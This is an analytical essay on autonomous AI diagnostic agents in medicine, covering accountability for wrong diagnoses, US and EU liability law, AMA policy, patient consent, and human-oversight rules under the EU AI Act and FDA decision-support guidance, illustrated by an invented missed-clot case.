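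The argument depends on AI being consistently better than physicians in real clinical work, and the evidence for that is thin. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that most comparisons use simulated vignettes and structured case narratives, which do not establish safety in real care. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, raises the same objection in TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. The article also describes research published in *Nature* in February 2026, which found that most patients cannot communicate with language models well enough to benefit from the models' knowledge. In Boston, AMIE's first choice matched the final diagnosis in only 56% of patients. Emanuel replies that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his forecast concerns the next four. He may be right about 2030, but a forecast cannot justify removing supervision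 from a system in use today.

Two of the people behind the article also have a commercial interest in the answer. TecnoAndroid reports that Khosla brought in his son Neal, who runs Curai Health, an online company that treats patients with AI and keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. Their reading of the studies may still be right, but this interest is a reason to check it.

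Another gap in the argument is that "human-AI hybrid" can mean more than one arrangement, and most of the experiments tested only one, in which a doctor reads the system's answer and may change it. They did not test people who set a system's limits, take over the cases it escalates and audit the rest. Evidence that case-by-case editing lowers accuracy is a reason to edit less, but it does not show whether people should stop setting the limits.

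*Beyond autonomy* argues that medicine needs AI teammates instead of AI doctors, with software gathering information, finding patterns and handling routine documents while clinicians supply context, ethical judgement and accountability. The commentary cites a Stanford study in which researchers combined the best-performing AI agent for each part of a diagnosis. The combination was right in 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for a system built from weaker but better-integrated agents. This is a strong reason to test the whole system as well as its components, but a weaker argument for adding a doctor, who is another component that has to fit with the rest.

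The commentary's best evidence for teamwork comes from note-drafting software. Clinicians using one such product spent 43% less time on documentation, but this benefit does not show that a doctor and an AI system diagnose better together than the system would alone.

Whyte defends the doctor's role more bluntly in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), doubting that anyone with chest pain wants a language model to treat them in the emergency department. Many patients would agree, though they might change their minds if the model were shown to be safer and the wait were much shorter.

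The two sides disagree about less than their titles suggest. *Beyond autonomy* accepts autonomous software for low-risk, high-volume sorting, such as reporting normal X-rays. Emanuel and colleagues limit their claim to cognitive tasks. They disagree about open-ended diagnosis, in which the system chooses its own questions and tests. Neither side can cite a system that has done this unsupervised for real patients with good results. Until one has, the case for bounded autonomy is strongest where an error would do little harm or the system can reliably identify the cases it should pass on.

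### Whether a policy leaves room for the individual

A clinician who sets limits for one patient keeps a good deal of control. With UpDoc, a doctor who knows that an elderly patient lives alone and fears low blood sugar can choose a higher target and a lower maximum dose. The software then applies these settings every day, more consistently than a busy clinic could. This fits the tracking condition for meaningful human control, because the doses would have been different if the doctor's reasons had been different.

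A patient's own doctor has less control when somebody else writes the policy. August AI's patients can get a renewal without contacting the doctor who first prescribed the drug, so that doctor loses a chance to reconsider it. Clinicians may still help set the limits, as when a company's medical advisers agree on them with a state office, but the patient's own doctor has no say. A policy gives this doctor real influence only if they can see that the system has acted, change the limits for their patient and take the case back.

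Bounded autonomy can give patients more control, since they no longer have to wait for an appointment to get a medicine they already take, but it can also reduce their control. An 80-year-old who has taken a cholesterol drug for years might want to stop. A renewal system's questions may cover side effects and new illnesses but not whether she still wants the treatment, and nothing in her answers would trigger an escalation. Gupta argues more generally that automating diagnosis cannot settle whether a treatment is affordable, tolerable or even wanted. She might not get the chance to say she wants to stop in an ordinary renewal either, if the clinic approves requests from a list without calling anyone.

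Policies can include only the reasons their authors thought of, so patients need a way to raise others. Nolla's patients can message a licensed physician in the app at any time, which helps if they know that software chose their treatment and if the physician has the authority to change it. If reaching a physician costs much more or takes weeks, patients with little money will in effect have no choice. Gupta warns against AI-only care for people who cannot afford a doctor.

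Under Utah's arrangement, each of Nolla's prescriptions also carries the identification number of an overseeing clinician, even though it is marked as coming from AI and no person wrote it. By the final phase, physicians may have read as few as one in ten of these prescriptions.

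## Who answers for a wrong diagnosis

If one of Nolla's prescriptions harms a patient, the identification number on it will lead to an overseeing clinician who may never have read it. Whether that clinician should answer for the harm depends on what "answer for" means. It could mean accountability, which is a duty to explain what happened and why; moral responsibility, which means that it is fair to blame someone; or legal liability, which is a duty to compensate the injured person.

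After a wrong diagnosis, the people who can explain the error, those who are to blame for it and those who pay compensation may be different. An engineer who can explain how an AI agent missed a diagnosis may have done nothing wrong. A legal system can also compensate patients without finding anyone to blame. Sweden's patient insurance, for example, covers avoidable injuries, including some from missed diagnoses, without proof of negligence.

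### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem of blame its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what the machine does. Matthias argued that this reasoning fails for machines that learn, because they form and change their rules while they run. If nobody could have predicted or prevented what the machine did, it is unfair to blame anyone. Society then has to give up such machines or accept some harms for which no one is responsible.

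Ibrahim Habli and colleagues similarly argue that nobody involved in AI-assisted care "robustly fulfill[s] the traditional conditions of moral accountability", as Aránguiz Dias and colleagues report.

Matthias's argument applies best to an agent that changes after deployment, for instance by learning from one patient and using what it learned on the next. The argument is weaker for an agent that adapts only within a case. The developer of such an agent cannot predict which question it will ask the next patient, but can run it on thousands of old cases and count how often it misses a clot. A developer who skips this test, or ignores the result, can be to blame for taking the risk, even if they could not foresee which patient would be harmed.

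In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. That person protects the technology, much as the front of a car protects the people inside by crumpling in a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts blamed the operators, although a light on their panel showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, and the valve was stuck open.

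Matthias fears that nobody will deserve the blame, and Elish fears that someone will be blamed anyway. Both can happen in the same case, because a family that finds no obvious culprit may blame the person whose name is on the file. The German clinicians who expected to remain responsible for work they had delegated had a similar worry.

Critics reply that responsibility never had to rest on one person who understood everything. Several people can each be to blame for their part in an error, although each share may be so small that nobody feels obliged to change anything. A hospital can also name someone in advance who will answer for a system. That is fair if the person accepts the job and gets the authority and information to do it, which the tracing condition for meaningful human control also requires. Without that authority and information, the person becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking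 the blame for errors they had little power to prevent.

Institutions can also be responsible. A hospital can keep records that no single employee has seen, pay compensation and change how it works. It cannot feel guilty, but many families want an explanation and some assurance that the mistake will not happen again, and a hospital can often provide both better than an individual can.

### Supervising software and supervising a junior colleague

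Medicine seems to have solved a version of this problem already. Senior physicians countersign residents' work and answer for it without having done it. g-AMIE is modeled on this kind of arrangement.

A supervising doctor can fairly be held answerable for a resident's wrong diagnosis because she can check and control his work. She can ask him why he ruled out a clot and tell from his answer whether he considered one. After a few months she knows what to check, because she has seen that he is good with heart problems and careless with drug histories. She can teach him and keep him away from cases he isn't ready for. She can also expect him to call when he is worried, and he can lose his licence for bad practice.

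A physician who signs an agent's work has much less information for judging it than she would have for a resident's work. She can ask the agent for reasons, but the reasons it generates may not reflect what produced the decision. She usually cannot retrain it, and an update can suddenly change its behavior. It may also send her far more cases than a resident could.

Software is easier to supervise than a resident in one respect. A hospital can run an agent on a thousand old cases and learn more about its weaknesses than most supervisors learn about a resident's in a year. But the physician who signs the diagnosis has this knowledge only if someone passes it on. The analogy with supervising a resident therefore fits the hospital better than the physician.

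A physician who supervises human staff does not answer for all of their mistakes. When a resident in the United States makes a mistake, the patient can usually bring a claim against the resident and the hospital that employs him. The supervisor's liability often depends on whether she supervised badly, though the rules vary by state. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so someone else must bear the share of liability that a resident would have borne. Comparing the agent to a resident gives no reason to assign that whole share to the supervisor.

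A physician who relies on a blood test is not to blame for a contaminated sample, only for failing to order the right test or misreading the result. This division of responsibility works because a laboratory does a well-defined job with a known error rate. An AI agent that decides which tests to order is doing part of the physician's own job, so it is much harder to say where the physician's work ends.

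### One missed clot and four parties

An invented case shows how the knowledge and control can be divided. A 48-year-old woman comes to a hospital's urgent-care clinic with chest pain that gets worse when she breathes in. An AI agent interviews her and estimates a 6% chance of a clot in the lung. It orders no D-dimer test, drafts the conclusion "strained chest muscle, no sign of a serious cause", and sends the file to a physician, who reads it for three minutes and signs. Four days later the patient collapses at home and dies from a clot.

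The agent chose its tests by expected loss, using the same invented figures as the earlier example: 0.5 units for the blood test, 5 for a scan and 100 for a missed clot. With these figures, testing this patient has an expected loss of about 3.9 units and doing nothing has 6, so the agent would have ordered the test. But two months earlier, a manager had halved the penalty for a missed clot to 50 because the agent was sending too many people for scans. That change lowered the expected loss to about 3.8 units for testing and 3 for doing nothing, so the agent did not order the test.

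The manager had some reason to make the change. For every 1,000 patients like this one, it avoids 1,000 blood tests and 621 scans but misses 57 clots that the old setting would have detected.

| Party | What they knew or could have found out | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the penalty affects testing, and how many clots the agent misses at each value | Set a minimum penalty, or made every draft list the tests the agent had considered and rejected |
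| Manager | That the agent would order fewer scans, and, by rerunning old cases, that it would miss more clots | Kept the old value, or asked a clinician to approve the new one |
| Hospital | That managers could alter clinical settings alone, and that physicians had three minutes per file | Required approval and retesting, or given physicians more time |
| Physician | The patient's symptoms, and that the file contained no D-dimer result, but not that the setting had changed | Ordered the test, spoken to the patient, or refused to sign |

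The physician deserves some of the blame. Bao and colleagues note that a clot in the lung is one of the most commonly missed diagnoses, and that doctors can miss it if they stop at the first plausible explanation. Pain on breathing in is a well-known symptom, and she could have asked why there was no test. But the same setting gave every physician at the hospital similarly incomplete files. Each would have had to notice the missing test for every patient, while one person rerunning old cases could have found the problem before it reached anybody.

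Small changes to the story would change who is to blame. If the agent had never asked whether breathing made the pain worse, the physician would have had little reason to suspect a clot from the file. Her main failing would then be that she signed without speaking to the patient, and if the hospital had designed her job that way, it would bear much of the blame. If the developer had changed the penalty in an overnight update, the manager would bear none of the blame.

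The duty to explain is divided differently again. The physician can explain why she signed, but not why the test was missing, because that requires the agent's log and the history of its settings. Bao and colleagues built a log into Decision2Care that lets a reviewer repeat any question using the information recorded at that point. With a similar record here, the hospital could rerun the decision at both penalties and see that the change in penalty removed the test.

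Every party in the case had some relevant knowledge and some control, so there is no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. There seems to be one only if people look for a single culprit who had enough of both. A true gap would require something like an agent whose own memory had gradually changed its behaviour in a way that reasonable testing could not have detected.

### What American law would do with the case

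Malpractice law in the United States is mostly state law. The patient's family would have to show that the physician owed the patient a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor, and caused the death by doing so. Experts would testify about whether such a doctor would have ordered the D-dimer test. The agent's advice would not normally excuse the physician from meeting that standard. The test detects 95% of clots in this example, so it would probably have detected this one, but the family would also have to show that treatment would have saved the patient.

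The hospital may have to pay for the negligence of a physician it employs. It may also be liable for its own negligence, such as letting a manager change a clinical setting without having anyone retest it afterward. The manager would probably not have to pay personally, because employers are generally liable for mistakes employees make in their work.

A claim against the developer would be harder. Product liability covers defective designs and inadequate warnings, but American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. In many states the family would also have to show that a safer, practical design was available. A minimum penalty for missed clots might qualify. The developer could argue that it had warned the hospital's physicians, which is often enough for makers of drugs and devices. It could also argue that the hospital had altered the product, but that argument is weak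 because the developer built the setting and could expect customers to use it.

Contracts can also affect who is liable. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software's developer was not liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts take the same approach, the developer of an agent that runs the whole diagnostic inquiry might avoid liability by requiring a doctor's signature at the end, whether or not that signature protects the patient.

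Other courts may be less forgiving. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts have begun to hold the makers and operators of AI systems responsible for their systems' behavior. The Alabama tool was also much simpler than a diagnostic agent. No American court appears to have ruled yet on a diagnosis in which an agent chose the questions and tests.

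### What changes in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, would make a claim against the developer easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products sold earlier remain under the 1985 directive. It is less clear how courts will treat an agent sold before that date and heavily updated afterwards.

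The directive includes software, and therefore AI systems, in its definition of a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it took reasonable care, so the family would not have to prove negligence. They would still have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive helps with each step that depends on technical evidence:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the agent's log and test results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
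- If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both once the family has shown that they are likely. The developer can try to rebut this.
- Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge its safety. A developer also stays liable for defects that come from its own updates, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

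The physician's signature would not reduce what the developer owed the family, because a manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced when someone else's act also contributed to the harm. A contract could not remove that liability either, so a licence like the one in Alabama would give the developer no defence against the family. It might still affect how the developer and the hospital later divided the cost.

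The family would have the most trouble proving that the agent was defective. One missed clot does not prove it, since no diagnostic method finds every clot, and the developer could argue that its agent misses fewer than physicians do. Under the directive, whether a product is defective depends on the safety people are entitled to expect. A court would have to decide whether that means the agent must perform as well as an average doctor, as well as the best available software, or well enough to catch a case that should have been easy.

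The manager's change could create a separate liability, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service can become liable as if they had made it. Adjusting a setting that the developer supplied and had considered in its safety assessment is probably not a substantial modification, but connecting the agent to a different language model or giving it new tools might be.

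Claims against the physician and the hospital for poor care would still depend on national law, which in most member states requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove when AI was involved, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The developer may therefore be easier to hold liable in Europe, while in the United States it will more often be the physician.

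### How jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI

Few malpractice claims reach a jury, but lawyers settle the others based partly on what they think a jury would do. To study how jurors might judge doctors who use AI, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). In each version of the case, the AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting a standard recommendation, but rejecting an unusual one gave doctors no similar protection.

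In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), about 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and said whether they would side with the patient who was suing.

| Scenario | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
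| Radiologist worked without AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged it, radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

A doctor who makes the same mistake as the AI gets little or no protection from the AI's agreement, but a doctor who overrules a correct warning is considerably worse off than one who had no AI. Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong, presumably because ignoring a warning from an unreliable system is easier to excuse.

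These results add to what Aránguiz Dias and colleagues call a "double bind", in which American malpractice law makes physicians responsible whether they follow harmful advice or ignore helpful advice. A doctor who fears a lawsuit has a strong reason to act on an alarm she believes is false. She has no comparable reason to check whether a reassuring draft left something out, which is the check the patient with the clot needed. Fear of liability could therefore lead to more unnecessary tests without making physicians better at catching an agent's omissions.

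Participants in both experiments read short written cases alone, without hearing lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. The AI in those cases gave one piece of advice and had not gathered the evidence. If it had, jurors might be more sympathetic to a doctor who never saw the crucial finding, or less sympathetic to one who signed off on the diagnosis without meeting the patient.

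### The American Medical Association's position

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, has spent much of 2026 trying to change these incentives, as its members want. In a survey by the AMA (2026), 81% of physicians said they use AI in their practices, and they ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in it.

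In October, the AMA released a voluntary framework for agentic AI that performs clinical functions. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that it assigns accountability by each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By these criteria, the manager and the hospital would be the most accountable for the missed clot, because they had the authority to change the setting and could have tested it. The developer would come next for allowing the change without a safeguard. The physician had authority over the final decision but knew less than any of them about why the test was missing.

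The AMA followed with a second document, on liability, which splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. It also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that set who covers whose losses. In November the AMA's House of Delegates went further and called for new laws. Bettelheim writes that the AMA wants legislation to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended when it injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits. Under its proposal, hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the policy would also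 protect physicians who decline to use a tool or follow its recommendation.

That last protection addresses the problem Bernstein and colleagues found. It would reduce the risk to doctors who overrule a false alarm, but it would also protect some who overrule a correct alarm.

Much of this builds on older AMA policy, which Tyroch (2026) reprints in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution asking the AMA to oppose AI as a substitute for physicians. Under that policy, developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and insure themselves against it. Anyone who uses a confidentiality agreement to hide a system's flaws is liable for the harm. Physicians should not be liable for a technology's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about it.

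There are good reasons to make developers pay for wrong diagnoses. They know the most about how their systems fail, can correct an error for every patient at once, and can spread the cost of insurance across their customers. But developers do not decide how many files a physician reviews in an hour, and full liability might keep useful systems off the market or make them too expensive for small clinics.

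Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe legal scholars' proposals to base liability on a system's degree of autonomy, but note that people disagree about where assistance ends and autonomy begins. The agent in the clot case ran the whole inquiry, yet its developer could call it an assistant because a physician signed the result. A rule that depends on the label rewards developers for adding a signature, even if the signature accomplishes little. It would make more sense to base liability on who controlled each choice. The developer and hospital would answer for the agent's questions and tests, and the physician for whatever a competent reader could have noticed in the time available.

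The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026) holds that physicians remain responsible for clinical judgement and that patients will rely on them for accountability. Three months later, the AMA was asking for protection from liability. These positions are in some tension, but they are compatible if physicians answer for their judgement and vendors answer for defective products. That division is clear when software measures something and a doctor interprets it. It is less clear for the omitted D-dimer test, because a product made that clinical judgement. The physician could call the omission a product defect, while the vendor could call it a matter of clinical judgement.

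The AMA represents physicians, who would benefit from the shield, and other groups also want the burden to fall elsewhere. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance, because hospitals cannot inspect how the systems work. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. If physicians got their shield in a state where a licence agreement also protected the developer, an injured patient might have nobody to claim compensation from. To prevent that, lawmakers would need to pass the AMA's insurance and vendor-liability proposals together with the shield.

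Professional discipline has a similar gap. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* gives its view that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. This keeps a human answerable, but a medical board's power to demand an explanation from someone and stop them practising depends on that person's licence, so it does not extend to an agent's developer. According to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026), the Federation of State Medical Boards began work in October on recommendations for overseeing clinical AI.

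### Building accountability into the agent

In *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026) propose addressing some of these problems through design. Every agent would consult an "ethical reasoning module", which reviews its decisions and records the trade-offs it considered. People could question and reject the agent's decisions, and high-risk or irreversible ones would trigger human intervention. The system would record who intervened, for legal accountability. Bisson and colleagues also want structured profiles of patients' preferences, better tools for hospital ethics committees, a public collection of test scenarios, and supervised trials in real care.

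In one invented case, a 67-year-old with advanced pancreatic cancer has exhausted two lines of treatment and wants to continue regardless of the odds. The agent recommends palliative care because further treatment offers little benefit and considerable toxicity. In another version, it follows the patient's wishes, and the treatment hastens death. Either choice is defensible, so reviewers would need to know whose values the agent had given priority and who had approved that.

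A record of names could help, but it could also make doctors a crumple zone, blamed for errors that others did more to cause. Nobody overrode anything in the clot case, so a log that identified only the people who intervened would omit the manager and the developer, who had done most to cause the error. Such a log might also discourage doctors from intervening, since their names would be recorded if they overruled the agent but might not be if they went along with it. The record should therefore cover changes to settings, updates and approvals as well as overrides. The AMA supports something similar for the AI tools that insurers use to review claims, which it wants audited after significant changes to the model.

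The proposal is short and conceptual, and Bisson and colleagues report no test of it. An ethical module would also have missed the problem with the clot if it treated the penalty of 50 as given, because whoever set that number had already made the ethical choice.

### What to tell patients and whether they can refuse

Patients can hold someone to account only if they know that an agent was involved. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the law professor I. Glenn Cohen concluded that existing American consent doctrine would not usually make doctors liable for failing to tell patients they had used AI. Cohen was writing before systems could interview patients and choose their tests, and patients may well think it more important to know about that than about software that helped to read a scan.

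Under the AMA policy that Tyroch reprints, patients who deal directly with AI should learn this at the start of the encounter. When AI affects a medical decision, clinicians should disclose and document its use, and disclose more when the risk of harm is greater. Patients should also be able to ask for an additional review by a licensed clinician.

Disclosure can be accurate and still mislead. In polling reported by KFF, more adults were open to health uses of AI if a human does the final review. The woman with chest pain might have felt reassured to hear that a physician had reviewed her case. She would have learned more if told that a program had interviewed her and chosen her tests, that the physician had read its report for three minutes without meeting her, and that nobody had tested for a clot. She could then have asked for the test, or known to come back if the pain got worse. After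 a harmful error, the family should also learn what part the agent played, since otherwise they may blame the only person whose name they know.

Telling patients about the agent should not make them responsible for its mistakes. A patient who agrees to be interviewed by software has not agreed to a badly chosen setting she could not have known about.

Patients can refuse a test or a treatment, but whether they can refuse the agent's involvement is a separate question. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a right to do so in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020). They argue that physicians help patients form and act on their own preferences, that AI systems can be biased and opaque, and that people can have reasonable concerns about how these systems will affect society. Under this right, a patient could object without showing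 that the AI was less accurate.

The main objection to letting every patient refuse the agent is that the hospital must keep enough clinicians to take histories without it, and other patients may wait longer as a result. The person who refuses may also get a worse diagnosis if the agent is better than the available doctor. Clinicians have reason to explain the likely consequences but still respect the refusal, since competent adults may already refuse treatments that would help them. The effect on other patients is harder to dismiss, and it will grow if hospitals stop training clinicians to work without the agent.

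A patient's right to a second review costs less to provide than a right to refuse AI diagnosis, and may protect patients almost as well if the reviewer can start again. A clinician who talks to the patient for ten minutes and can order a test might find a clot that the agent missed, whereas one who only rereads the agent's file will lack the same information the agent did. Patients can use either right only if somebody tells them about it before the physician signs the diagnosis.

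## What the law requires of human oversight

Liability law decides who pays after a wrong diagnosis causes harm, while other laws set conditions that a system must meet before a company can sell it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. American law has no such general requirement, but it exempts some software from device regulation if a clinician can check the reasons for its recommendations. Both approaches depend on a person who can judge the system's work, but neither specifies how to prove that the person can do so.

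### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), these include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an independent inspection body must assess it before sale. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs such an assessment under EU device law, so a commercial diagnostic agent would almost always count as high-risk.

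According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (usually the developer) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the hospital to take, or do both. These measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

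1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

In the chest pain case, these powers would let an overseer reject a diagnosis of heart attack, or stop the agent before it ordered a scan. The list does not expressly include reopening an earlier choice, for example by having the agent ask whether the pain came on suddenly. A regulator could argue that overseers need this power too, because nobody can oversee an inquiry effectively if they can only discard its result. A developer could answer that a reject button and a stop button are enough, but the regulator seems to have the better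 argument, because the measures must match the system's autonomy, and an agent that runs the whole inquiry has a lot of it.

If an agent stops partway through diagnosing a patient with chest pain, the patient is still in pain and has no diagnosis. A safe state would therefore have to include a clinician who knows that the agent has stopped and can take over.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Article 14 has no similar rule for diagnosis, although a second person who examined the patient independently might notice what the first had missed.

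### Automation bias and the hospital's duties

The Act's wording on automation bias is weak. It requires only that overseers can stay aware of the tendency, and the trained physicians in Pakistan still followed planted errors. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act places this duty on providers, although the bias comes from both system design and working conditions. Developers do not control working conditions such as whether a physician gets three minutes per file. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of people's awareness of it. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to draw on research into how people work with AI, and to hold both providers and the organisations that use their systems accountable.

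Awareness is also hard to enforce. A hospital can show that its physicians attended a course, but a physician who accepted a wrong diagnosis may have known about automation bias, so the error does not prove a lack of awareness.

Hospitals have their own duties as "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Arguably, a physician who cannot order a D-dimer test without a manager's permission lacks authority, and one with 200 files to review in a day lacks support. But the Act sets no minimum time per case and lets hospitals organise their own staff.

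Hospitals must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. They must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for many missed cancers, which can take a year or more to discover.

Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when AI makes or assists decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which leaves out most medical devices. A separate transparency rule, in force since August 2026, generally requires that people know when they are talking to an AI system. It would apply to an agent that interviews patients, but not to one that works only from their records.

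### When the EU duties begin

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) confirms that medical devices have the later date. However, Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so an agent that does this could face the earlier date. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

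Article 14 therefore does not yet bind the makers of diagnostic agents, and there is no evidence from real care about what it achieves.

The rules may also change before 2028. In December 2025, the Commission proposed taking medical devices largely out of the AI Act, but the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the member states did not adopt this in the Omnibus deal of May 2026. The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) was disappointed because it had wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through device law instead of under two parallel sets of rules.

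Parliament's health committee has since moved toward the industry's position. On 3 December 2026 it voted by 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to remove duplicate requirements in the two laws and to have the Commission propose rules tailored to AI devices. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote in mid-December, before negotiations with the member states. TÜV-Verband, a German association of inspection companies, which earn money from independent checks, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such checks could create new risks for patients.

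The industry has a point that duplicate paperwork does not protect patients, but the MDCG notes that device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. If the Commission replaces Article 14 with a device rule, that rule must cover the same abilities to protect patients equally well.

Article 14 already has a gap for software that hospitals build themselves. Under the MDCG's reading of the AI Act, a device that a hospital makes for its own use is not high-risk. Device law allows hospitals to make such devices only under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets the patients' needs. But some hospitals may be able to build a diagnostic agent from a general-purpose language model without having to comply with Article 14.

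### Software that American clinicians can check

In the United States, Congress decided in 2016 that some decision-support software is not a medical device, which frees its makers from having to seek FDA authorisation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) set out the four criteria. To qualify, software must meet all of them:

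1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a healthcare professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

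The fourth criterion relies on the clinician to catch the software's mistakes. If a doctor can see which guideline led a program to recommend an antibiotic, and can check that it fits the patient, there is less need for the FDA to inspect the program first. Frier Levitt, another law firm, says the FDA recommends disclosing the software's intended use, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs, and how the developer built and validated the algorithm. This information helps a doctor judge how far to trust the program in general, but not whether it is right about a particular patient. To judge that, she also needs to know the facts of the case and which facts are missing.

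The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026 and issued a replacement, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but companies rely on it to predict what the agency will do. Two of the changes matter for AI agents.

The FDA has become more willing to accept software that gives a single recommendation, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The 2022 version of the guidance favoured a list of options. The FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements against software that offers one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One recommendation is quicker to read, but it gives the doctor no alternatives to compare. An AI agent can also make one option look like the only appropriate one by failing to order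 the test that would have supported another.

The other change, the National Law Review reports, is that the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a clinician can independently review a recommendation. A doctor with two minutes to act cannot check much, even if the software displays everything.

### Applying the American test to an agent

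The chest pain case shows how differently the criteria treat a reference tool and an agent.

| Criterion | Program that answers a doctor's question from guidelines | Agent that runs the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Meets it if it uses only written findings | Fails if it interprets the electrocardiogram or the scan |
| Displays or analyses medical information | Meets it | Doubtful, because it also questions the patient and orders tests |
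| Supports a professional with recommendations | Meets it | Fails if it places orders itself or advises the patient |
| Professional can review the basis | Meets it if the doctor can open the guideline | Doubtful, because the basis includes every earlier choice |

Software that advises patients or caregivers is generally a device, as the training organisation CITI Program notes. A developer could try to meet the first three criteria by having the agent read only written reports, leave the interview to a nurse, and ask a doctor to approve each order. Whether the agent counts as a device would then depend on the fourth criterion.

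The basis for an agent's final recommendation includes the questions it asked, the tests it rejected and the probabilities it assigned along the way. The physician in the missed clot case could not review the halved penalty because it was not in the file. A full log would help, but she might then have forty steps to read. Chest pain is also urgent and the agent is highly automated, so the FDA would probably treat an agent that runs the whole inquiry as a device.

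The agent could still reach the market, but its developer would have to seek FDA authorisation, as UpDoc did for its insulin software. The FDA could then ask how well the agent and its users perform. Patients might be safer with a device that the FDA has examined than with exempt software that relies on a hurried doctor.

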